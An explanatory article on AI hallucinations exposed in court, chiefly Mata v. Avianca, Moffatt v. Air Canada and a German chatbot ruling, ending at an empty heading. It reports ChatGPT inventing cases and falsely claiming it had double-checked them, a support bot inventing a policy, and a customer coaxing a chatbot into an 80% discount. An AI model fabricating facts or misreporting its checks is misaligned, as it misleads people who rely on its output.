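# AI hallucinations exposed by courts and liability rulings, and what they show about other delayed AI failures

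## What is an AI hallucination, and how does it become a matter for a court?

An AI hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text that plausibly continues the text it receives. It does not look facts up unless it has a search tool.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. A person who asked only once would have seen a confident answer in the right form and had no particular reason to doubt it. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

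Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways, and some prefer "confabulation". OpenAI's summary of its own research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", but this doesn't specify what a statement should be checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) begins with an example in which a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which of the two it is checked against. Courts mostly avoid this problem when the question is whether an earlier decision exists, because a judge either issued it or did not.

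A hallucination such as a wrong birthday matters to hardly anyone except the person who asked. It becomes a matter for a court when someone copies it into a document filed in a case. It can also be the subject of the dispute, when a customer relies on a chatbot's false answer and sues over the loss.

### What a citation is for

Lawyers make much of their argument to a judge in a written document called a brief. In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, much of that argument consists of citing earlier decisions. U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a precedent as a decision in an earlier case with similar facts and legal issues, and adds that judges will generally follow it unless a party can show that it was wrong or that the earlier case differed significantly. An earlier decision that supports one side can therefore help that side a great deal, so the other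 side has good reason to read it closely.

A citation is the address of such a decision. Here is a real one:

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023)

The case is named after its parties, Roberto Mata and the airline he sued, Avianca. "F. Supp. 3d" is the reporter, the series of volumes that prints the decisions. It stands for the third series of the *Federal Supplement*, which covers federal trial courts. The number before it, 678, is the volume, and 443 is the page on which the decision starts. The brackets give the court, the Southern District of New York, and the year. Most readers now find the decision by typing the citation into Westlaw or Lexis, the two big commercial databases of American law, or into a free website.

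The citation system lets a judge check a lawyer's account of the law. It also saves work, because a reader who recognises the form of a proper citation will often assume that there is a decision behind it. A fabricated citation, which refers to a source that does not exist, can mislead such a reader because it can have the parties, volume, page, court and year all in their proper places.

A filing that cites invented cases harms people other than the person who filed it. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the ruling on the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, lists some of the harms. The opponent spends time and money exposing the fakes, and the court loses time it could have spent on other cases. The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and judges find their names on opinions they never wrote.

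### What the filer promises

American federal courts most often apply Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (U.S. Courts) to such filings. The rules date from 1938 and govern civil cases in the federal trial courts. Rule 11 requires lawyers to sign every pleading, motion or other paper they file. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, calls the signature a significant act and observes that lawyers often sign without considering what it means.

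Under Rule 11, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing that law. A lawyer may be wrong about the law, or make an argument that is unlikely to succeed, without breaking the rule. But as Castel pointed out, an invented decision is not existing law and gives no serious ground for changing it. The obligation continues after filing, so anyone who keeps relying on a cited case after learning that it does not exist breaks the rule again.

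Nothing in this forbids the use of AI. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a ...", and faulted the lawyers for giving up their job as gatekeepers. Some courts have since made this duty explicit. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filers must verify in their filings that the authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

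Rule 11 also binds self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer (American courts say "pro se"). The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases that involve hallucinated material. It held 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, and according to UNC Law Library, about 60% of them involved self-represented litigants. The word "filer" here means anyone who submits a document to the court, lawyer or not.

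### From suspicion to sanction

A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes on a lawyer or party for misconduct in a case. Under Rule 11, an opponent can ask for a sanction, but the filer can avoid it by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days. The judge can also act without a request by issuing an order to show cause, which describes the suspect conduct and requires the filer to explain why it did not break the rule. Because the judge is then both accuser and decision-maker, the federal appeals court that covers New York requires the judge to find bad faith. When an opponent asks for the sanction, unreasonable conduct is enough.

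Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a recent example from Cleveland. In 2025, a lawyer who was suing the city filed a brief against its request to dismiss the suit. About two weeks later, the city told the federal court that four of the cases in her brief did not exist. The judge could not find them either, and gave the lawyer until September to produce copies or explain why she could not. She sent in 1,395 pages of case law, which did not include the four cases. The judge then called a hearing at which the lawyer had to say why the court should not hold her in contempt. She offered three other cases with similar names or different dates, and said she had used AI to draft the brief only when the judge asked. The court ordered her to pay $7,500.

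Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to deter the filer and others in a similar position from repeating the conduct. The official commentary on the rule lists the options in roughly increasing severity: striking out the offending paper, admonishing the lawyer, requiring attendance at a seminar, imposing a fine, and referring the lawyer to disciplinary authorities, who can suspend or revoke the lawyer's licence.

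Recent outcomes cover most of that range. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine told a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up procedures at her firm to prevent a repeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). The federal appeals court for the western states barred two California immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months, according to the headline of Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. They had not checked citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended the Cleveland lawyer indefinitely. The complaint against her covered five client matters, one of which had ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment, so the four invented cases alone do not explain the suspension.

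In England, the penalty for a lawyer has gone as far as removal from the profession's register. The respondent in the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) was a foreign lawyer registered to work in England and Wales. He faced disciplinary proceedings over a criminal conviction for knowingly employing a man who had no right to work in the country. Acting as his own lawyer, he filed a defence containing false citations and quotations from an AI tool. He then admitted this to the regulator in an email that he had also drafted with AI, and which contained more false citations and quotations. The regulator did not allege dishonesty, but the tribunal struck him off, in its first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. According to the Law Gazette, a trade paper for solicitors, the tribunal stressed that either the conviction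 or the false AI material would have been enough by itself. The tribunal also found that mere typing errors in citations were not serious enough to count as misconduct.

### Three levels of detectability

Most errors that language models make never reach a court. It helps to sort them by how people discover them, if anyone does.

Users can spot some errors immediately. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. Anyone can count the one D and discard the answer within seconds. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that early language models often produced text that was nonsensical or clearly wrong, and that the fluency of modern ones makes false statements harder to spot.

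Other failures are delayed but traceable. The user misses them when reading the AI's output, and they surface later through damage that somebody can trace back to that output. In the Cleveland brief, for example, the four cases looked sound enough to file, but an opponent discovered the problem about two weeks later when trying to look them up.

Errors in the last group leave no event to trace. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can still claim back her deposit. The chatbot wrongly answers that the deadline has passed, so she drops the matter and loses the money. She files nothing, her landlord has no reason to object, and no third person reads the answer. Because nobody finds such losses, nobody can say how common they are.

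This scale from easy to hard combines two things that can vary independently, the delay before anyone discovers the error and the possibility of attribution. Attribution means establishing that a given harm came from a given AI output, and who is responsible for it. A reader may spot a false sentence on an anonymous web page within a minute but never learn whether a person or a model wrote it. An invented citation may sit in a court file for years, yet whoever finally looks it up can immediately trace it to the person who signed the filing.

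Courts have an unusual advantage in that they can hold a filer responsible for an invented case without proving that an AI model produced it. That proof can be surprisingly thin, and often depends on the filer's own admission, as it did in Cleveland. Westlaw's standard warning on decisions that discuss such citations describes them only as "likely generated by AI tools". But because the filer vouched for the document, the filer is responsible whether the case came from a chatbot, a careless assistant or the filer's own imagination. This works well against filers, but it doesn't give courts a comparable way to hold the company that trained the model responsible.

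A fabricated citation can be traced, but only if someone checks it. UNC Law Library points out that the known cases are only those in which someone caught the filer and a court reported it. If neither the opponent nor the judge looks up a fabricated citation, it stays in the filing and may help win the argument.

Still, invented citations belong to the middle level, because the error goes unnoticed at first but someone identifiable is penalized once it is discovered. There are now more than three years of evidence on whether this delayed penalty is enough to change what filers check, what models produce and what developers build. The answer is relevant to any other AI failure whose damage appears late but can still be traced to its source.

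## How did the invented cases in Mata v. Avianca come to light?

The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and they told the court so 14 days after the filing that cited them. The lawyers who had cited the cases took another 71 days to admit that ChatGPT had written them. Judge Castel sanctioned them 113 days after the filing, in an order dated 22 June 2023 that recounts these events.

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief that later defended Mata's lawyers against sanctions, reports that he first sued in July 2020, while Avianca was bankrupt. The bankruptcy automatically halted that suit, and Mata filed a new one in February 2022, which Avianca moved to federal court. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel,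 allows two years for such claims, and in January 2023 Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the case as too late.

Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the time limit. Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years, searched for decisions that said so. His firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, mostly handled injury claims in New York's state courts, and he did not know this area of federal law. The firm subscribed to a research service called Fastcase, but a billing error had cut off its access to federal cases. It had no account with the more expensive Westlaw or Lexis.

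Schwartz therefore tried ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that the bankruptcy tolled the time limit. ChatGPT made the argument in general terms but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up".

Schwartz was not a member of that federal court's bar, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked it for flow and grammar but had read none of the cases.

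### From the first challenge to the admission

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They named seven missing decisions and put each name in quotation marks.

In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison pieced together a timeline from the court file. He quotes Avianca's lawyers on the leading case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. They had searched for it by name and citation, then for the passages Mata's lawyers had quoted from it. One passage relied on a 2008 appeals court decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, but the only *Zicherman* they could find was a 1996 Supreme Court decision that did not address the time limit.

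LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and later testified that he thought ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to get. Neither man withdrew the filing.

The court searched for the cases itself and could not find several of them. On 11 April, 41 days after the filing, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of eight decisions or have the suit dismissed. The next day he added *Zicherman* to the list. Schwartz testified that he took these orders to mean the court had looked for the cases without success.

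LoDuca asked for an extra week, writing that he was on vacation, though it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit, again written by Schwartz, with copies of eight of the nine decisions. Two were real and came from Fastcase. Schwartz had gone back to ChatGPT for the other six, as he explained in a declaration reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. The affidavit described the copies as possibly incomplete and attributed them to an unnamed "online database". Willison noticed that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots that still showed an arrow from the ChatGPT interface.

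LoDuca also said in the affidavit that he could not find *Zicherman*, which "Varghese" cited. He did not explain how an appeals court could have relied on a decision that nobody could find.

Avianca's lawyers wrote to the court the next day. They had searched the federal courts' electronic records for the docket numbers on two of the copies and found different cases. The court asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had supposedly decided "Varghese", about the case. The clerk answered that no party of that name had appeared there since its electronic filing system began in 2010. In *Order to Show Cause*, issued on 4 May, Castel (2023) called the situation "an unprecedented circumstance", listed six decisions that appeared to be bogus and told LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

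The first admission came on 25 May, 85 days after the filing, when Schwartz swore in an affidavit that he had got the six cases from ChatGPT and that LoDuca had taken no part in the research. Castel then extended the proceedings to Schwartz and the firm.

### The "Varghese" opinion

"Varghese" had a caption, a docket number and the names of three judges, and it addressed the exact question in dispute. Maulsby and colleagues cited such features to argue that the fakes were not immediately suspect. Castel examined the text of "Varghese" in detail and attached a copy to his order.

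All three judges are real people. Two sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but the third, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth. That mismatch proves little by itself, since American appeals judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts. But the docket number belongs to an unrelated case, *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the citation, 925 F.3d 1339, leads to a page in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts on page 1291 and was decided by another appeals court.

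The facts of the invented Varghese case change partway through. At first, Susan Varghese is suing over the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese. Then the plaintiff is Anish Varghese, who says the airline overbooked his flight from Bangkok to New York and refused to let him board. He files for one kind of bankruptcy and later appears to be in another. The airline has also gone bankrupt, in China. The text breaks off without a conclusion.

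At the hearing on 8 June, Castel put the story to Schwartz and asked, "Can we agree that's legal gibberish?" (Neumeister, 2023, *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them*, Associated Press). Schwartz said he had thought the confusion came from excerpts taken from different parts of a longer opinion.

Castel checked a dozen of the other decisions that "Varghese" cites. Four do not exist, and their citations lead to other cases. Two more, including *Zicherman*, pair a real decision's name with a false citation. The remaining six are real but do not say what "Varghese" cites them for. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, is about Rule 11 sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. Someone who checked only whether those six cases existed would have found them all and might have concluded that "Varghese" was sound.

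The other fakes had similar problems. "Petersen v. Iran Air" confused the District of Columbia with Washington state and cited itself as a precedent. "Miller v. United Airlines" applied a treaty on international flights to a crash on a flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also mentioned a United bankruptcy in 1992, though the airline seems to have first gone bankrupt in 2002.

Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for decisions that favored his client and got them, although real law offered his argument little support. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* noted that Castel dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late. He held that a bankruptcy cannot pause the treaty's two-year limit.

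### What Schwartz checked, and what ChatGPT answered

Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites that display a decision when someone types in its citation, and that he had searched for the full "Varghese" opinion and "couldn't find it". When Castel pointed out that he had cited it anyway, Schwartz replied that he had not believed ChatGPT could produce completely fabricated cases. His testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before the April affidavit. Castel thought the timing made no difference, because either way Schwartz had made a submission to the court without disclosing the failed search.

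Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and he filed screenshots of its answers. In one, ChatGPT apologised for earlier confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that "Varghese" did exist and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. When Schwartz asked whether the other cases were fake, it answered that they were real and in the same databases, according to Slashdot's *Lawyer 'Greatly Regrets' Relying on ChatGPT After Filing Motion* (2023).

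Willison objected that ChatGPT had no means of double-checking anything. People asked whether they are sure often reply that they have checked, so a model trained on their writing tends to produce the same reply. The reassurance was therefore another hallucination, and it gave Schwartz no independent evidence that the cases were real.

Schwartz gave two accounts of asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real. On 25 May he presented its answers as assurances he had relied on. On 6 June he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that "Varghese" was fake, and that ChatGPT's answer had confirmed his suspicion. Judge Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

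In late May, Willison found it surprisingly hard to get ChatGPT to expand "Varghese" into a full opinion without obvious warnings, and wondered whether the copies filed in April were a deliberate attempt to cover up an honest mistake. The chat log that Schwartz later filed makes this less likely. In the log, which Maulsby and colleagues quote, Schwartz asked to see "Varghese", and ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" and supplied what it called a brief excerpt. Castel did not find that Schwartz had set out to manufacture the opinions.

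### Bad faith without proof of intent

Because Castel had raised sanctions himself, he could impose them only if he found bad faith. Maulsby and colleagues argued that bad faith required actual knowledge that the cases were false and an intention to defraud the court. They added that any lawyer would have known such a fraud would soon come out. At the hearing, one of them, Ronald Minkoff, blamed "carelessness, not bad faith", and said Schwartz had been "playing with live ammo" while thinking he was using a standard search engine.

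Castel used a broader test called conscious avoidance, which a person meets by being aware that a fact is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. Courts accept this in place of knowledge even in criminal cases, but negligence or foolishness alone is not enough. By 25 April Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, knew that the court could not find the cases, and had failed to find "Varghese" and "Zicherman" himself. Castel concluded that Schwartz knew these two cases very probably did not exist and had deliberately avoided confirming it.

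LoDuca knew less than Schwartz, largely because he had not asked. Castel held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the March filing without any inquiry, especially as he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. LoDuca then swore to the April affidavit without any basis and lied about the vacation.

Rule 11 makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Castel found nothing exceptional here. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, LoDuca and the firm jointly, payable to the court. He also ordered them to send the sanctions order and a transcript of the hearing, with a letter, to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Each judge's letter also had to include a copy of that opinion. Castel did not order an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

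Rule 11 limits a sanction to what deterrence requires, and Castel judged that $5,000 was enough. The firm had already arranged training on AI, so he saw no point in ordering more. The lawyers had clean disciplinary records, and he believed their remorse. He also took into account the publicity they had already suffered. Avianca had done most of the work of exposing the fake cases, but it received none of the money because it had not asked for its legal costs.

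### The invention or the cover-up?

Castel wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. The nine findings of fact he cites as examples of their bad faith suggest that he meant it. Only one is about how Schwartz prepared the March filing, and the other eight are about what happened after Avianca's challenge, such as the vacation letter, the April affidavit and Schwartz's claim that ChatGPT had merely supplemented his research. Schwartz had done all his research with ChatGPT, apart from a failed attempt on Fastcase and the retrieval of two real cases there.

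Castel based his finding against Schwartz on the April affidavit. In his view, poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable. Schwartz might well have escaped a sanction if he had withdrawn the filing in March. LoDuca would have been at greater risk, because Castel considered signing without any inquiry to be bad faith from the start.

So the order gave lawyers a strong reason to admit mistakes quickly and a reason to make at least some inquiry before signing. It put less pressure on a lawyer who made a brief, poor check and confessed at once.

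AI changed how the cover-up worked, although the law firm Seyfarth was mostly right about the sanctions when it commented that the case's main lessons "have nothing to do with AI". An order to produce a copy normally exposes a nonexistent case quickly, but ChatGPT could write the missing opinions on request. This gained the lawyers only nine days, because the longer texts gave others docket numbers, judges' names and further citations to check.

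The order imposed nothing on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which was not a party to the case. Castel did not mention it in his findings. Maulsby and colleagues complained about the warning on ChatGPT's homepage that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". They argued that this could be said of almost any web search, and would hardly lead a reasonable person to expect wholly invented cases. They offered this as an excuse for Schwartz but made no claim against the company.

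### The expectation that publicity would be enough

By the time of the hearing, the story had spread around the world. About 70 people packed the courtroom, according to the New York Times report *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023), and Seyfarth described an overflow room with a video feed. Maulsby and colleagues wrote that hundreds, if not thousands, of articles and posts had repeated the accusation. They called their clients "poster children for the perils of dabbling with new technology" and argued that a sanction would serve no further purpose.

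Before Castel ruled, federal judges in Texas and Illinois ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in their filings or that a human had checked its output, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the text of the fake "Varghese" opinion from the appendix to Castel's order, with links from its citations, according to UNC Law Library. Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image. Schwartz's defence lawyers had listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in the first version of their brief, but they caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

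Many observers expected the embarrassment to teach other lawyers to check ChatGPT's answers. Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics professor at New York University, told Weiser and Schweber that the publicity had "an unintended silver lining in the form of deterrence". The legal commentator David Lat urged Castel to go fairly easy on the two men. In *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*, Lat (2023) wrote that their failure had given lawyers across the country a valuable lesson, to trust ChatGPT a little and verify a lot with other sources. Willison hoped that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake.

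Two years after the June 2023 ruling, Damien Charlotin's database listed 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called his own prediction that Mata would deter other lawyers naive. The prediction had been reasonable, because Schwartz's excuse was that he had not known ChatGPT could invent a case, and after the ruling few American lawyers could easily say the same.

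## What did the Air Canada chatbot ruling decide?

The ruling made Air Canada compensate a customer for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website. On 14 February 2024, Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. In *Mata*, the lawyers who believed a chatbot had to pay, but here the deployer, the company that offered the chatbot to its customers, had to pay the person who believed it.

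### The chat and the refund claim

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, according to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer, which told customers who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", that they could apply for the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

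The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada said it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the representative had said whether a passenger could apply after travelling.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt first applied for a refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home. Because that application came before the flight, the linked page may not have ruled out a refund for the second ticket, though Rivers did not address this point.

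Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for weeks. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot, and on 8 February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. The admission came 89 days after the chat, and the ruling came 460 days after the chat.

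### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which a seller can commit by not taking reasonable care to ensure that what it tells customers is accurate. A claimant has to prove that the seller owed them a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and did so negligently, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

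Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. The airline had already conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading. On negligence, it argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. Rivers wrote that Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. For the same reason, Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, since Moffatt had looked into the discount before booking and kept pursuing it afterwards.

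Rivers found Air Canada careless because its chatbot gave a wrong answer and the airline offered no good explanation for it. Rivers did not examine how the airline had built, tested or monitored the chatbot.

### The "separate legal entity" argument

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

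The idea that the chatbot was a separate entity was Rivers's interpretation of an argument Air Canada did not explain, though later accounts, such as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, often attribute it directly to the airline. Both versions of the argument were weak. The airline's version would also have covered human employees, and companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers rejected the separate-entity version because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat window.

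A contract term might have given Air Canada a better defence. The airline referred to its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but never produced the relevant part, so Rivers refused to consider it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law professor Steve Hedley (2024) shared the decision with an email list for private-law scholars. Another member, quoted in an email from Daly (2024), asked whether the airline had meant an "entire agreement" clause, which limits a deal to what is in the written contract, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a Canadian consumer.

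### How the tribunal reached $812.02

Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the price of the two tickets and two fares of $380. Air Canada offered no evidence of a different bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted the $380 but added taxes and airport charges, for a total of $979.48. Rivers subtracted this from the $1,630.36 that Moffatt had supposedly paid and awarded the difference, $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the order to $812.02.

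Both totals contain a $10 slip, and each one cost Moffatt money:

| | Rivers's total | Correct total of the items listed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for both flights | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Due at the bereavement fare | $979.48 | $969.48 |
| Damages | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Air Canada also wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and the airline could not show that they had.

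### Did the chatbot hallucinate?

The case is widely known as one where a company paid for an AI hallucination. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) discusses it under a heading about chatbot hallucinations and calls the refund policy "fabricated". *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by AI, classifies the chatbot's answer as "generated output".

The decision does not support calling the error an AI hallucination. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he described chatbots only as automated systems that respond to what a user types. Lawyers at McMillan pointed out that this one may have matched keywords in a question to prewritten answers. In that case, the error may have come from an inaccurate or outdated script.

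The date makes it more likely that the chatbot followed a script. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Language models already existed, but few companies then let them answer customers. The answer's precise deadline, named form and working link also suggest that an employee wrote it, though a language model could have produced them too.

This affects how far the ruling reaches. A company has little defence if an employee wrote a false answer into a script, but if its language model gave a false answer despite having accurate documents to work from, it could argue that it chose and tested the system with reasonable care. Rivers did not have to address that argument. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If Air Canada's chatbot was itself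 pre-programmed, the ruling hardly changed the law.

### How much weight the ruling carries

The ruling supports the principle that a company must take reasonable care over what its chatbot tells customers and cannot avoid responsibility by treating the chatbot as a separate party. It also suggests that linking to the correct information is not enough when the chatbot's answer is wrong.

The ruling binds no court. The law firm Lerners noted that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and Rivers decided this one from documents, without an oral hearing. Air Canada, represented by an employee, supplied neither the contract nor evidence about fares. Hedley called the ruling a "low-level decision" and found the problem "only rather superficially analyzed", though he expected many similar cases to follow.

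Few other courts have decided a case like Air Canada's. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision as of June 2026. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, published that October, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) knew of no reported case in South Africa, but thought courts there might well reason as Rivers did.

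California enacted AB 316 in 2025 without waiting for a case. The law prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

### A German ruling on a chatbot that did hallucinate

The closest later decision came from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments and is run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On 3 April 2025, its website chatbot wrongly said yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two further questions, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended with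 an offer to book an appointment.

The association sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once, then had it instructed to answer neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. It admitted the error but refused to sign an undertaking not to repeat it or to pay the association's €260 in costs.

In court, Aesthetify made arguments that Air Canada had not made. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, so no human had decided to make these statements. It also said that an outside contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. Finally, it argued that consumers knew AI makes mistakes.

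The judges rejected all of this. They relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated contracts assembled by software as acts of the company behind the software, even though no human worked on the individual documents. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, as the quick repair showed. The judges knew of no general public awareness that chatbot answers need checking. They thought many people trusted machines more than humans, and that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected its customers to distrust.

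Because the association wanted an injunction under unfair-competition law, it did not have to prove carelessness. The judges nevertheless considered what would follow if a duty of care applied. They reasoned that patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, so a careful company would have realised that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer and prevented it before launch. This partly fills the gap that *Moffatt* left. The reasoning may not apply to less predictable questions, or to businesses outside health care, since German courts are especially strict about health care. The judges also left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question.

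The court banned the three claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's lawyers read the Canadian and German decisions together as a possible move towards strict liability, in which a company is liable for its chatbot's statements however careful it was. Strict liability describes the results fairly well, although Rivers formally applied a test of reasonable care.

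Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reported that a Munich court has also issued a temporary injunction against Google over false statements in its AI search summaries, but Google both develops and deploys that system.

### Invented policies that never reached a court

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant then made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Some asked customer support and received an email signed "Sam", which said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reported. An AI system had written the email, and no such policy existed.

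Users posted the explanation on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Within days, co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." Everyone involved, including the company, described the explanation as a hallucination, according to Fortune. There is no such agreement about the Air Canada answer.

It came out quickly because many customers had the same problem at the same time and discussed it publicly on the same forums, so the company had to confirm or deny the policy. Nobody has established how many people cancelled, and none of the reports mentions compensation.

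Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a different kind of chatbot invention, which the owner of a small British business described on Reddit in February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the company's chatbot to offer larger and larger discounts, until it produced a code for 80% off. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The business cancelled it and refunded the deposit. The only source for the story is the owner's anonymous post.

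Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the doctrine of apparent authority to chatbots. Under this doctrine, a business is bound by an agent's promise if the business led the customer to believe that the agent could make it. This could protect customers more than *Moffatt* does, because they would not have to prove carelessness. It would probably not help someone who talked a chatbot into making an offer, since that person could hardly claim to have reasonably trusted the offer.

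### Why Moffatt could prove the error

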